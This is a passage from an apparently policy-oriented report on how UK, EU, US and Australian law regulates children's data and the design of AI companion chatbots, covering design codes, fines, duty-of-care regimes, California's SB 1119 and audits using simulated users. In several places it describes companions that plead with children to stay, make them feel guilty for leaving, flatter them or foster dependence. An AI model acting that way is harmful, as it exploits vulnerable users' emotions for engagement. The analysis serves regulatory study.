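The ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023) reports, for example, that YouTube turned autoplay off by default for 13- to 17-year-olds, TikTok made under-16s' accounts private, and Facebook and Instagram limited ad targeting for under-18s to age and location. The ICO concedes that nobody can know how much of this was due to the code, since other European regulators and American politicians were pressing the same companies. The timing still makes it likely that the code had some influence.

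The count of 128 is a rough measure because it gives a new help page the same weight as millions of private accounts and relies on what companies chose to announce. Wood also wrote to 50 companies asking what they had changed, and only eight replied.

Outside the largest platforms, the response was weaker. In the ICO's surveys of online services, the share that had recently changed something to conform fell from 37% in 2021 to 27% in late 2022. Some had already finished making changes, but interviews suggested that others felt little urgency because the ICO had taken so little punitive action.

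A follow-up study recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. At the four largest companies, tools such as parental controls were now the biggest category, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) sees this as a dilution of the code, because defaults protect children automatically, while parents have to find, understand and switch on a tool. She also offers a more innocent explanation, that these companies had already built their default protections. A company can make teenagers' accounts private by default only once, so the shift is weaker evidence of backsliding than it first appears.

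In 2024 the ICO began pressing social media and video platforms directly. *Children's code strategy* (2025) reports that the ICO engaged 32 platforms in the first year and that eight made changes after it intervened. The changes affected at least 747,000 UK children, or 6% of those aged 3 to 17. Planned changes could raise the total to as many as 3 million, though this figure may count children who use several platforms more than once. The table shows the position in May 2025.

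| Issue | Platforms engaged | Made changes | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Profiles private by default | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Location tracking | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Age checks | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Some of the other platforms didn't need to change anything. Recommender systems are the closest equivalent to an AI companion's replies, because they largely determine how long people stay. The ICO was examining whether recommenders harmed children's wellbeing by keeping them online. No platform changed its recommender, and two declined a voluntary audit. Companies seem to have been more willing to hide children's profiles than to change the recommenders that hold their attention.

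### Fines and investigations

The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for misusing children's data (ICO, *Improving online privacy*). The fine concerned conduct from before companies had to conform to the ICO's age-appropriate design code. In February 2026 the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million and MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 (ICO, *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks*, 2026). Slaughter and May's *Children’s privacy in focus* explains that neither company had a lawful basis for processing the data of children under 13. DLA Piper's *Protecting children online* (2026) interprets the fines to mean that a service accessible to children must protect them even if it was never meant for them.

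That message matters for any companion app that relies on an "adults only" line in its terms. But all three fines were mainly about young children's data and companies' failure to keep those children out or get parental consent, and none penalised a company for features that kept children engaged.

The ICO's investigation into TikTok's recommender could lead to such a penalty, but it has moved slowly. TikTok appealed against a notice requiring it to provide information, and the ICO was still contesting that appeal more than four years after the deadline to conform, according to its *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025).

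### Product changes are not measured wellbeing

No published study appears to have linked the changes made under the code, such as private accounts, to children's measured wellbeing. The ICO expects children to benefit, but said in its 2025 review that it had no evidence yet of how they were experiencing the changes.

The available indicators are not encouraging. Internet Matters' *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026), a yearly UK index, reports persistent levels of online harm under the heading "No significant shift". 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) also finds significant evidence that risks persist. However, harm might have risen without the code, and an index that follows all children cannot separate the code's effect from the effects of other changes.

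DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a study for the UK government, points to a broader lack of high-quality causal evidence on how digital technology, including AI chatbots, affects children's wellbeing. Some of the code's effects could still be tested. YouTube turns autoplay off by default for 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds, so researchers could compare how the two groups' viewing and sleep changed after 2021, much as others did with South Korea's gaming curfew. The pandemic and the end of school would complicate the comparison. A company could get a clearer answer by introducing its next default a few months early for a random half of teenagers.

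### American and European versions

Several US states have adopted their own versions. The four in the table differ mainly in the harm they target.

| Law | Start date | Central requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Planned for July 2024 | No use of children's data that the company knows, or has reason to know, is materially detrimental to their health or wellbeing |
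| Maryland Kids Code | October 2024 | Design and data use consistent with children's best interests |
| Nebraska Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | January 2026 | Protective defaults and tools for features that increase use, such as infinite scroll and notifications |
| Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | January 2027 | No foreseeable compulsive use or emotional distress resulting from design or data use |

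California's act follows the UK code most closely, but a federal court blocked it in 2023 before it took effect. Maryland's act defines a child's best interests by listing harms that companies must avoid. This gives companies more certainty than the UK's test does, but makes it harder to address harms that legislators didn't foresee.

Vermont's act may be the most useful for regulating companions. It defines compulsive use as repetitive use that materially disrupts major activities such as sleeping or learning, which would fit a teenager who chats until 3 a.m. every night. Under the act, however, the content of the media a minor views cannot establish compulsive use or distress. A companion's plea to stay is both content and design, so if the state challenged it as design, the company would defend it as content. Nebraska's approach avoids this dispute by focusing on features, but it would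 not regulate most of the conversation.

In the EU, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission published guidelines on this duty in July 2025. They recommend private accounts by default and switching off features that contribute to excessive use (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Platforms can comply in other ways.

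According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025*, platforms should warn minors that interacting with an AI feature differs from interacting with a person, and their recommender systems shouldn't rely on data capturing all or most of what a minor does on the platform. The provider of a companion with a long memory would find the second recommendation very hard to follow, because the conversation is nearly everything the child does there.

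The guidelines don't cover most companion apps, though, since a private chat is not an online platform. The Commission says chatbots could be covered if they are integrated into a service designated under the Act, and it has questioned X about its chatbot Grok. A teenager could therefore have more protection using a chatbot inside a large social network than using the same chatbot in its own app.

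### The standards applied to a 14-year-old's companion

Suppose a 14-year-old boy in Leeds talks to an AI companion every night. The app stores what he tells it, messages him when he has been away, and uses conversations to improve its model. The company sells him a subscription and shows no ads.

**Private by default.** On a social network, private default settings hide a child from strangers. They would change little for the boy, whose chats are already hidden from other users, unless the app let people publish conversations or characters. The standard would have a larger effect on how the company uses his chats, because the code limits this to what is essential for the service unless the child switches on more. The app can answer the boy without training future models on his messages, so training on them should be off by default.

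This would restrict engagement optimization in a way the code's drafters probably didn't plan. A company like Chai, which trained reward models on millions of conversations, would have to leave out most children's chats. But the boy would still be talking to a model optimized for what kept adults coming back, so this would protect his data more than his experience.

**Profiling.** An app that works out that a child is loneliest on Sunday evenings, and sends an offer then, is profiling the child for commercial reasons. That should be off by default. Adapting replies to the child's mood is harder to classify, because the company would argue that personal responses are the core service, for which the code doesn't require an off switch. The ICO has said that it will look very carefully at such claims. Detecting signs of suicidal thoughts is also profiling, but there is a compelling reason to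 keep it on.

Notifications are the clearest example of a nudge to stay engaged. The code lists "timed notifications that respond to inactivity" among strategies that may harm children's wellbeing. A message from a companion saying it has missed the child, sent after two days of inactivity, fits that description almost exactly. An inspector could open a test account, leave it unused for a week and count the messages it receives.

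It is less clear whether the ICO's guidance covers pleas made during the conversation. The most effective reply in the farewell experiments hinted at something the user would miss, which is close to what the ICO tells companies to avoid when a child decides whether to continue. The company could argue that the feature doesn't depend on the boy's data, because the model would produce the same hint for anyone. But the model uses his messages to write every reply, and those messages are personal data. The ICO would therefore have a reasonable argument that its guidance applies, though it hasn't yet tested that argument on a companion.

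The nudge standard could apply to a character that keeps asking a child for secrets. A request such as "Tell me something you've never told anyone" encourages the child to disclose personal data that the app doesn't need to hold a conversation. But a friend might ask the same thing, and a rule against every personal question would make the companion useless. A regulator could more easily object to requests repeated after the child has declined to answer.

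To minimize data collection, the code treats each part of a service separately. A music app, for example, needs different data to find a song than to recommend one. By the same reasoning, the companion could offer long-term memory as an option and otherwise keep only the data it needs for the current conversation. The boy should be able to choose memory without also agreeing to the use of his data for training.

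The code sets no fixed deletion date, so a company could argue that its companion needs a child's old chats to remember what the child told it. Deleting the chats would limit the damage from a leak and make it easier for the child to switch to a rival, but it could also destroy a history the child values and evidence the parents would need if the chatbot harmed the child. Letting children see, export and delete individual memories seems better than deleting everything on a schedule. A ban on memory for minors would go further than the code does.

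None of the 15 standards specifically addresses how warmly a product talks to a child. A companion could keep a child's chats private, forget them each night and never send a notification, yet tell him at every bedtime that it loves him and that nobody else understands him. It could also agree with everything he says, since a model can flatter a user from a single message, without a profile.

The best-interests test could in principle cover such replies, since it includes emotional development. But it applies through the company's use of personal data, and the ICO's expertise is in data rather than adolescent psychology, so it would struggle to justify deciding how much affection is good for a 14-year-old. Several US states now regulate this directly by restricting excessive praise or simulated romance, as Protzmann describes in *AI Chatbot Companions*.

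### The Replika fine

Italy has already applied data protection law to an AI companion. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was concerned that an app which affects people's moods could increase the risks for children and emotionally fragile users. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

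The Garante fined Luka on more conventional grounds than that concern. It found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no way of checking age even though it said it excluded minors. It also found faults in the age checks Luka introduced later, and opened a separate investigation into how the company used data to develop and train its model.

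The case shows that a European regulator can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to act against a foreign companion app, without a law on companions or a design code. But Luka could correct all three failings with a documented legal basis, a clearer notice and a working age check, without changing the character's personality, so users' relationship with it might change little. The investigation into training could matter more, because companies can train a model to be more engaging.

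### The four questions

The UK code has broader reach than most companion laws because it doesn't need to define a companion. It covers, for example, an assistant that children use for homework and then for comfort. But it is limited by its link to personal data, and Posos Devrani notes that the ICO has not updated it for AI systems. Still, the code includes an example close to an AI companion, a talking teddy bear that sends a child's speech to the company to personalise the bear's responses.

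Companies would probably comply fastest with rules on notifications, training settings and memory controls, which a regulator can check with a test account. The follow-up study found that AI chatbots already had some default protections but, according to Posos Devrani, concluded that the reason for them was unclear. American lawsuits over children's suicides may have done more to bring about these protections than British or European regulation.

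Stopping messages that ask a child to come back to the app would probably have little effect on emotional dependence in a child who opens it every night unprompted. The effect could be larger for a child who had begun to use the app less. Providers could measure this cheaply by switching off the messages for some teenagers and comparing how much they sleep and see friends with teenagers who still receive them.

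The UK code has lasted better than the American laws based on it, partly because it builds on established data protection law. According to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that affect the code are now in force. They write a duty to consider children's needs into the main data protection statute. But the British government no longer thinks design standards are enough for social media. Its *Growing up online* sets out a social media ban for under-16s and a rule against chatbots offering children sexual role-play.

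The EU is instead trying to strengthen design standards. Its proposed KIDS Act would turn parts of the Article 28 guidelines into binding rules and extend design duties to AI companions and general chatbots. Galissaire explains that the protections would apply unless the provider used age assurance to establish that the user was over 18. A company that chose not to check its users' ages would therefore have to treat them all as children. This would remove the advantage that companies still have under California's companion law when they don't know their users' ages.

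## Duty of care and risk assessment

A statutory duty of care leaves a company to work out what harm its service could foreseeably cause and which reasonable steps would reduce it, whereas a design code specifies which protections companies should build.

Suppose a companion app messages a 15-year-old at 11 p.m. to say that it misses her. Under a duty of care, the company should have checked before launch whether such messages would keep teenagers awake. It breaks the law if it never checked, or if it found a problem and did nothing, even if this girl slept well. If the law instead bans a list of features, the company is at fault only if late messages are on the list. If the law relies on lawsuits after harm, nothing happens until she or her parents sue and prove that the app injured her.

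Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the UK government proposed the duty-of-care approach, argues that any list of rules for online platforms is outdated almost immediately. He makes this argument in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords. It is even stronger for AI companions, because a banned farewell phrase can be replaced with a new one, and a duty to reduce harm from farewells would cover the new phrase too.

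But companies can't easily tell when they have met a broad duty, so the UK had Ofcom, the communications regulator, write codes of practice. A company that follows the codes counts as having met its duty, so in practice the codes work much like the list Wright wanted to avoid. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the duty, told the same committee that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the legislation specifically mentions, notably content removal and age checks.

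### The cycle, step by step

In this example, a company with 200,000 users under 18 (an invented figure) wants to give its AI companion a long-term memory.

1. **Identify.** Staff list what could go wrong. Memory might deepen attachment, keep bringing up painful subjects or expose secrets in a leak.
2. **Assess.** They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Tests suggest that 0.5% of the young users, or 1,000 children, would stay up much later. Two children might receive encouragement to harm themselves because the model returns to an old conversation about it.
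3. **Mitigate.** The company switches memory off by default for minors, stops the model from recalling conversations about self-harm, and repeats the tests.
4. **Document.** It records the estimates, the options it rejected and who approved the launch.
5. **Audit.** An outsider checks the records and perhaps reruns some tests.
6. **Enforce.** A regulator can demand the records, order changes and impose a fine.

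Someone still has to judge how much each estimated harm matters. Two possible suicides may matter more than a thousand late nights. The risk assessment cycle is weakest at the start, because the company chooses which risks to look for. If nobody lists lost sleep as a risk, nobody measures it or has to reduce it.

### Five versions of the duty

| Law or proposal | Who must act | Harms that count | Outside check |
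|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | User-to-user, search and pornography services | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Ofcom can demand information or an expert's report |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Illegal content and risks to rights, elections, minors, health and wellbeing, among others | Independent audit every year |
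| Australia's code for designated internet services | Many online services, including generative AI | Self-harm, violent and sexual material | The eSafety Commissioner approves and enforces the code |
| US Kids Online Safety Act (stalled) | Social platforms, games, messaging and video services that minors are likely to use | Listed harms, including compulsive use and suicidal behaviour | Independent audits of the largest platforms |
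| California's SB 1119 | Companion chatbots open to children | Physical, financial, severe psychological, privacy and discrimination harms | Independent audit every two years, at first only for large companies |

Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue under the UK Act and 6% of turnover under the EU law. The EU's list of harms is better suited to regulating engagement optimization because it includes serious damage to physical and mental wellbeing. The UK Act requires companies to consider features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay, but only when assessing the risk from harmful content.

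The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Civil liberties groups feared that platforms would hide lawful material, for example about sexuality, to avoid accusations of causing distress. The sponsors responded with an exception for content that a minor deliberately searches for or requests. That exception could remove much of the bill's duty of care for AI companions, because nearly everything a companion writes answers something the user has typed. Most private chats with a model would probably fall outside the bill anyway, because it defines a platform mainly as a forum for user-generated content.

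In November 2024, Australia's government promised to add a general "digital duty of care" to its online safety law. The duty would go beyond the existing codes, which focus on particular kinds of material.

### The record on feeds

In the UK, the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and its main duties to protect children in July. Pornhub, Reddit and other services introduced age checks for British users. Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act, of £20,000, to the message board 4chan for ignoring a request for its risk assessment.

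Much of Ofcom's later work has also concerned content and access. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's provider, Aylo, was keeping children away from pornography (Ofcom, 2026). X has begun sending the regulator quarterly reports on how it responds when users report suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). These are real changes in what companies do, but neither concerns how long people stay on the service.

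The first measurement of effect came from Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), a review that the Act requires at least every three years. It found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content in the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

Witnesses to the Communications and Digital Committee offered several explanations. Wright suggested that harms were multiplying, so a lack of progress might not mean failure. Woods pointed out that the codes arrived late and enforcement had barely begun. Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft law, blamed Ofcom for reading its powers too narrowly, in particular by denying that platforms must actively look for illegal content.

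Wright may be right, but without a comparison group nobody can distinguish his explanation from plain failure. Woods's explanation is easier to test because, if he is right, exposure should fall as enforcement increases. Two weeks after Collins gave evidence, the government laid a new code before Parliament that partly delivers what he wanted. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, explains that the code and related amendments recommend using software to detect previously unknown child abuse images and removing illegal content from children's recommended feeds.

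The EU's best example is the TikTok Lite case. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on the risks the article covers. The Commission objected that TikTok had launched rewards for watching videos in France and Spain without this assessment. That was enough to start the case, without proof that anyone had become addicted, and TikTok eventually withdrew the rewards.

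A company that has submitted an assessment is harder to challenge, because the regulator must show that the assessment was inadequate. Galissaire reports that in April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to adequately assess and reduce the risk of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook. The Commission's findings in the case over TikTok's addictive design are also preliminary.

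Critics also find the published assessments thin. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign and research organisations, reviewed the first round in 2025 and complained that the reports concentrated on harmful posts, neglected the platforms' own design and gave outsiders little data to check. This is partly because a candid report can become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers have good reason to make it vague. Keeping reports secret would encourage candour, but then journalists and researchers couldn't expose a bad one. A sensible compromise would keep the full assessment confidential and require companies to publish a few standard figures, such as how many minors use the service after midnight.

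### Why private chats escape

Legislators wrote the older laws for services where people see what others post. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the UK Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

The Act could therefore cover an assistant that searches the web, but it does not cover a companion that only talks, remembers and expresses love. If an app lets users share conversations, the Act applies to what they share. This means the most private product, where nobody else can notice a problem, is the most likely to fall outside the Act. A provider could also take its companion out of the Act's scope by removing web search, which would not make the companion any safer.

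The case of Grok, the chatbot built into X, shows the difference between sharing content and generating it. People used Grok to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and the images spread on X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later, according to its *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). It could do so because X is a social network. The same update sets out the Act's limits for chatbots. According to Captain Compliance's *Ofcom Investigates AI Companion Chatbot Service Under UK Online Safety Rules*, Ofcom has also investigated a companion service, but over age checks for pornography, not users' attachment to the chatbot.

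The UK has partly closed the gap. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes two Acts that became law on 29 April 2026. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the online safety duties to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features.

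The first power covers a broad range of products, but only harms that involve illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI to commit serious offences. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), one peer objected that the government's amendment did not address harms to children more generally, and that a family whose child is "entrapped by a chatbot" has nowhere to turn because the regulator need not handle individual complaints. The objection is fair, because the power could cover a companion that encourages suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not one that makes a lonely child feel guilty for logging off, which is legal.

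The second power could apply to lawful designs, but using it may take time. Ministers had to publish a progress statement within three months of the Act. They then have a year to put the first regulations before Parliament, or about six months more if they explain the delay, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. That could push the regulations to early 2028, although the government has promised to move faster. Meanwhile, the regulator, Ofcom, is studying AI companions. It published a discussion paper on them, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on 24 November, the same day it reported that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots.

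The EU's proposed KIDS Act would close the gap for children. Galissaire explains that the authorities that supervise the AI Act would oversee companions and general chatbots, while those that enforce the Digital Services Act would continue to oversee social networks. A social network with a companion inside it could therefore answer to both. This split would put people who understand AI models in charge of companions, but the regulators who gained experience from the TikTok cases are those who enforce the Digital Services Act.

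Australia has moved fastest. Its code took effect for AI companions in March 2026 and applies based on what a system can produce, whether or not other users can see the chat. According to Fraser and colleagues, a provider must assess the risk that its system will generate restricted material, such as sexual content or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and control access. If the risk is medium, it can choose between age checks and safeguards that reduce harmful output. The maximum penalty is about A$50 million.

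The code also applies to sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to follow Australian law. This gives the regulator some influence over small companion apps that are built on other people's models and would be hard for it to find one by one.

In October 2025, before the code took effect, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to the providers of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children from sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm. A company that fails to answer can face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. The notices require companies only to report on their safeguards, so a company could comply by accurately describing poor ones. But the answers give the regulator information about private chats that it could not get by browsing.

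A companion that never produces restricted material could meet the Australian code and still make a user dependent on it. Fraser and colleagues therefore argue for an open-ended duty of care arising from the provider's power over its users, with no fixed list of harms or vulnerable groups. This duty would cover a recently bereaved adult as well as a child. But it would leave a company unsure whether ordinary warmth was lawful, so the duty would need guidance with examples.

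### California's Adam's Law

California has gone furthest in applying risk assessment to AI companions. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, which disputes liability.

The law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as SB 243, California's first companion law. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children, so they no longer benefit from not knowing users' ages.

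From 1 July 2027, the statute requires a company to carry out an assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to Californians (CalMatters, 2026). The company must summarise its tests for each "covered harm" and describe its methods, including the research and public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. This requirement is useful because standard tests missed problems in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

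The covered harms include foreseeable physical or financial harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Psychological harm counts if it is severe and foreseeable "to a reasonable child". That wording could fail to protect the children most at risk from a companion. They may be unusually lonely or already unwell, and a company could argue that a reasonable child would not have been harmed.

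The company must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" any risk in the assessment. The law itself prescribes some measures. By default, long-term memory and push notifications are off for children, who can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. A limited exception on memory applies to those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also have a protocol for suicidal users and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, among other behaviours.

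SB 1119 is therefore part duty of care and part list. An earlier draft contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of covered harm to minors, but legislators removed it. The remaining duty covers only risks that the company has identified, so a company that looks less carefully may have fewer problems to address. Prosecutors could still argue that its assessment was not the "comprehensive" one that the law requires.

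Independent audits are meant to catch such cases. Each covered company must be audited by 1 January 2029, or before its first public launch if that is later, and then every two years. It must also be audited before releasing an update whose assessment shows increased risk to children. The auditor can see all the documents reasonably needed for the work, though the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

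Most of the results stay private. The state attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report "for cause". The public gets a high-level summary on the company's website. An outsider will learn whether a company passed, but probably not how often its chatbot failed a test.

The auditor mainly checks whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The audit report must also describe how the company tested its mitigations. The law doesn't clearly require the auditor to test the companion with new conversations, and an auditor who only reads documents could approve a companion that is well documented but harmful. An earlier version of the law, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have had the attorney general write standards for auditors and their reports. The enacted law instead has two alternative audit sections, and which one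 applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. Only one of the sections has its own rules on auditors' independence.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 20,000 children could cost $100 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but only over matters such as the default settings, the crisis protocol and the chatbot's prohibited behaviour, not over a careless risk assessment.

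According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, business groups called the bill overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that its costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The concern about costs is reasonable, because a company that changes its model every month might need a dozen assessments a year, although a single assessment can cover several comparable chatbots. Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, expects companies to need a clear definition of a substantial modification, because even tuning a bot to be warmer could count as one.

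Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This protects startups, but it probably also exempts most dedicated companion apps, even though such apps did poorly in the health-emergency test that JCOTS cites. OpenAI and Google would have to pay for audits, while a small company offering a companion app to 14-year-olds would not. A better exemption would depend on how many children use the product, or the state could pay for a short standard test of small apps.

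Companies that exclude children avoid nearly all the duties, including the risk assessment. Some will find excluding children cheaper than meeting those duties. Their adult users then have little legal protection beyond SB 243's rules on disclosure and suicide.

### Testing a companion with simulated users

In one respect, an AI companion is easier to audit than a social media feed. A feed depends on what millions of people post and click on that day, so nobody can fully reproduce it before launch. A developer can run an unreleased companion privately and send it the same message 10,000 times. Other models can simulate users, as one did in the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues. This lets auditors test how the companion responds to rare users, such as a suicidal teenager, without exposing a child to the replies. Auditors can also give two versions of a companion the same conversations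 and compare the replies.

Rare cases matter because so many people use these products. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of interactions involve suicidal thoughts or intent, or, by their calculation, more than a million conversations a week. A test that sampled ordinary chats would contain few of these conversations, but an auditor can design one in which they make up half of the sample.

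The main objection to testing for emotional dependence is that it develops slowly. Brinsa, a consultant, argues that it can build up over a hundred exchanges through tone and memory, without any single reply that a filter would catch. Simulation can answer part of this objection, because software can run a month of evening conversations in a few hours. But the test becomes weaker the more interaction it takes for the harm to appear.

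Suppose an auditor simulates 1,000 users for 30 evenings each and finds nothing wrong. For a fault that shows up in a single conversation, the audit provides 30,000 trials. If the trials are independent, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. For a pattern that appears only over a whole month, such as gradually turning a user against her friends, the audit provides only 1,000 trials, and the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. In an app with two million users, a pattern at that rate could affect 6,000 people.

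A deeper limitation of simulated users is that they do not get lonely, lose sleep or stop seeing friends. A simulation can show that a companion keeps asking a user to stay, but not how a month of such requests affects a person. Kirk and colleagues needed weeks with real people to see wanting and liking diverge. Simulated users may also be more polite and consistent than a real 13-year-old who lies about her age. An auditor could leave out the background cues that trigger harmful replies, as standard tests did in the study by Williams and colleagues.

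Auditors can therefore check what a companion says more easily than what a feed shows, but measuring a companion's effects on people is probably no easier. A good regime would test an update on simulated users before release, then introduce it gradually and compare real users who have it with those who don't. Adam's Law loosely covers testing before release. After release, it relies mainly on repeat audits and complaints, which are unlikely to reveal a slow decline in the time users spend with friends.

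Bernstein proposes a stricter system modelled on the regulation of drugs and medical devices. Companies would have to prove that a companion was safe before selling it, and regulators could recall products already on the market. She argues that if all companies had to meet the same minimum safety standard, careful ones would not lose users to less careful rivals, and that the power to recall would encourage testing even if regulators rarely used it. Recall seems more practical for companions than approval before sale, because a year-long trial before every update would make most updates impossible, including ones that fix safety problems, whereas a regulator could order a company to restore the previous version of a model within days.

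### How the duty performs on the four questions

Whether a duty of care covers AI companions depends almost entirely on whether legislators wrote it with chatbots in mind. The UK's original Act and the Kids Online Safety Act mostly miss private companions, while Australia's code and Adam's Law cover them. Neither the code nor Adam's Law requires a company to assess whether adults are becoming dependent.

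Most companies will probably file the required reports, because regulators can easily see when one is missing. The TikTok Lite case shows that a missing report alone can stop a feature. Regulators will find it much harder to check whether a company has looked thoroughly for problems, and they will need staff who can run their own tests.

The effect of these duties is unproven. The British figures on exposure to harmful content are discouraging, but they cover only nine months and don't measure compulsive use. California could learn more by surveying teenagers about their sleep, friendships and chatbot use before July 2027, then following them alongside teenagers in a state without such a law. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies may apply California's settings across the country.

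A duty of care is attractive mainly because it can cover a new tactic without a new statute. In the United States, though, the risk assessment may be vulnerable to a court challenge. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a block on the risk-assessment requirement in California's earlier design code, because the requirement made companies give opinions on whether content might harm children. California can argue that Adam's Law concerns the company's own product, but companies may reply that the product consists of speech. The law's provisions are severable, so if a court struck down the restrictions on what a chatbot may say to a child, the default settings and audits could remain in force.

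## Design defect and protected speech

In American courts, a rule or lawsuit about how a company builds its product is more likely to succeed than one about the content it delivers. A state can probably require a video app to turn off autoplay for children, but it would have much more trouble requiring the app to hide videos about dieting, even if those videos did more harm than autoplay.

Two bodies of law produce this difference. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including speech by companies. It also limits the damages people can win over speech, because a court has to enforce the award. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post.

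The distinction between design and speech is fairly easy to draw for a feed, because users write the posts and the company builds the software that ranks them. It is harder for a companion, whose software writes the words itself.

### How courts test a law that affects speech

When a company challenges a law under the First Amendment, judges usually work through these steps:

1. They ask whether the law burdens expression at all. A rule on how to store passwords does not.
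2. They ask whether the law depends on content, meaning the topic or message. If it does, they apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Most laws fail. If it doesn't, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that is not substantially broader than necessary. Many laws pass.
3. They check how much of the law the company is attacking. A company can challenge a law as applied to itself or "on its face", for everyone. A facial challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

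A law can also be void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Most rulings on feeds and design codes concern preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the case continues. Judges grant them when the challenger seems likely to win, so the final result could differ.

### Feeds and like counts

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms remove and rank posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged both laws. The Supreme Court's majority reasoned that selecting and arranging other people's words is a form of expression, and that a platform does this when it applies its own standards to a feed. A state therefore can't make a platform change its feed because the state would prefer a different balance of views.

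The Court did not extend this reasoning to algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online", and left open how the First Amendment treats them. It also sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied *Moody* to SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds. The court thought an algorithm was more likely to be expressive the more it carried out human editorial decisions, and probably not expressive if it merely gave users what they seemed to want. On this view, a company that optimizes a feed purely for engagement has a weaker claim to be speaking than one that promotes posts it considers important.

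NetChoice had given detailed explanations of only a few of its members' platforms. The judges couldn't tell which feeds were expressive, so they left the restrictions on feeds in place.

The same Ninth Circuit judges blocked a provision that hid like counts from minors by default. A platform could tell a child that other people had reacted to a post, but not how many. The court held that the provision restricted a particular message and failed strict scrutiny, because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. It upheld the provision making minors' accounts private by default, since a child could still send any message to friends.

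Although most people would call a like counter a design feature, a court did not treat it as one because its whole function is to tell the user something. Nearly everything an AI companion does has that function too.

### California's design code

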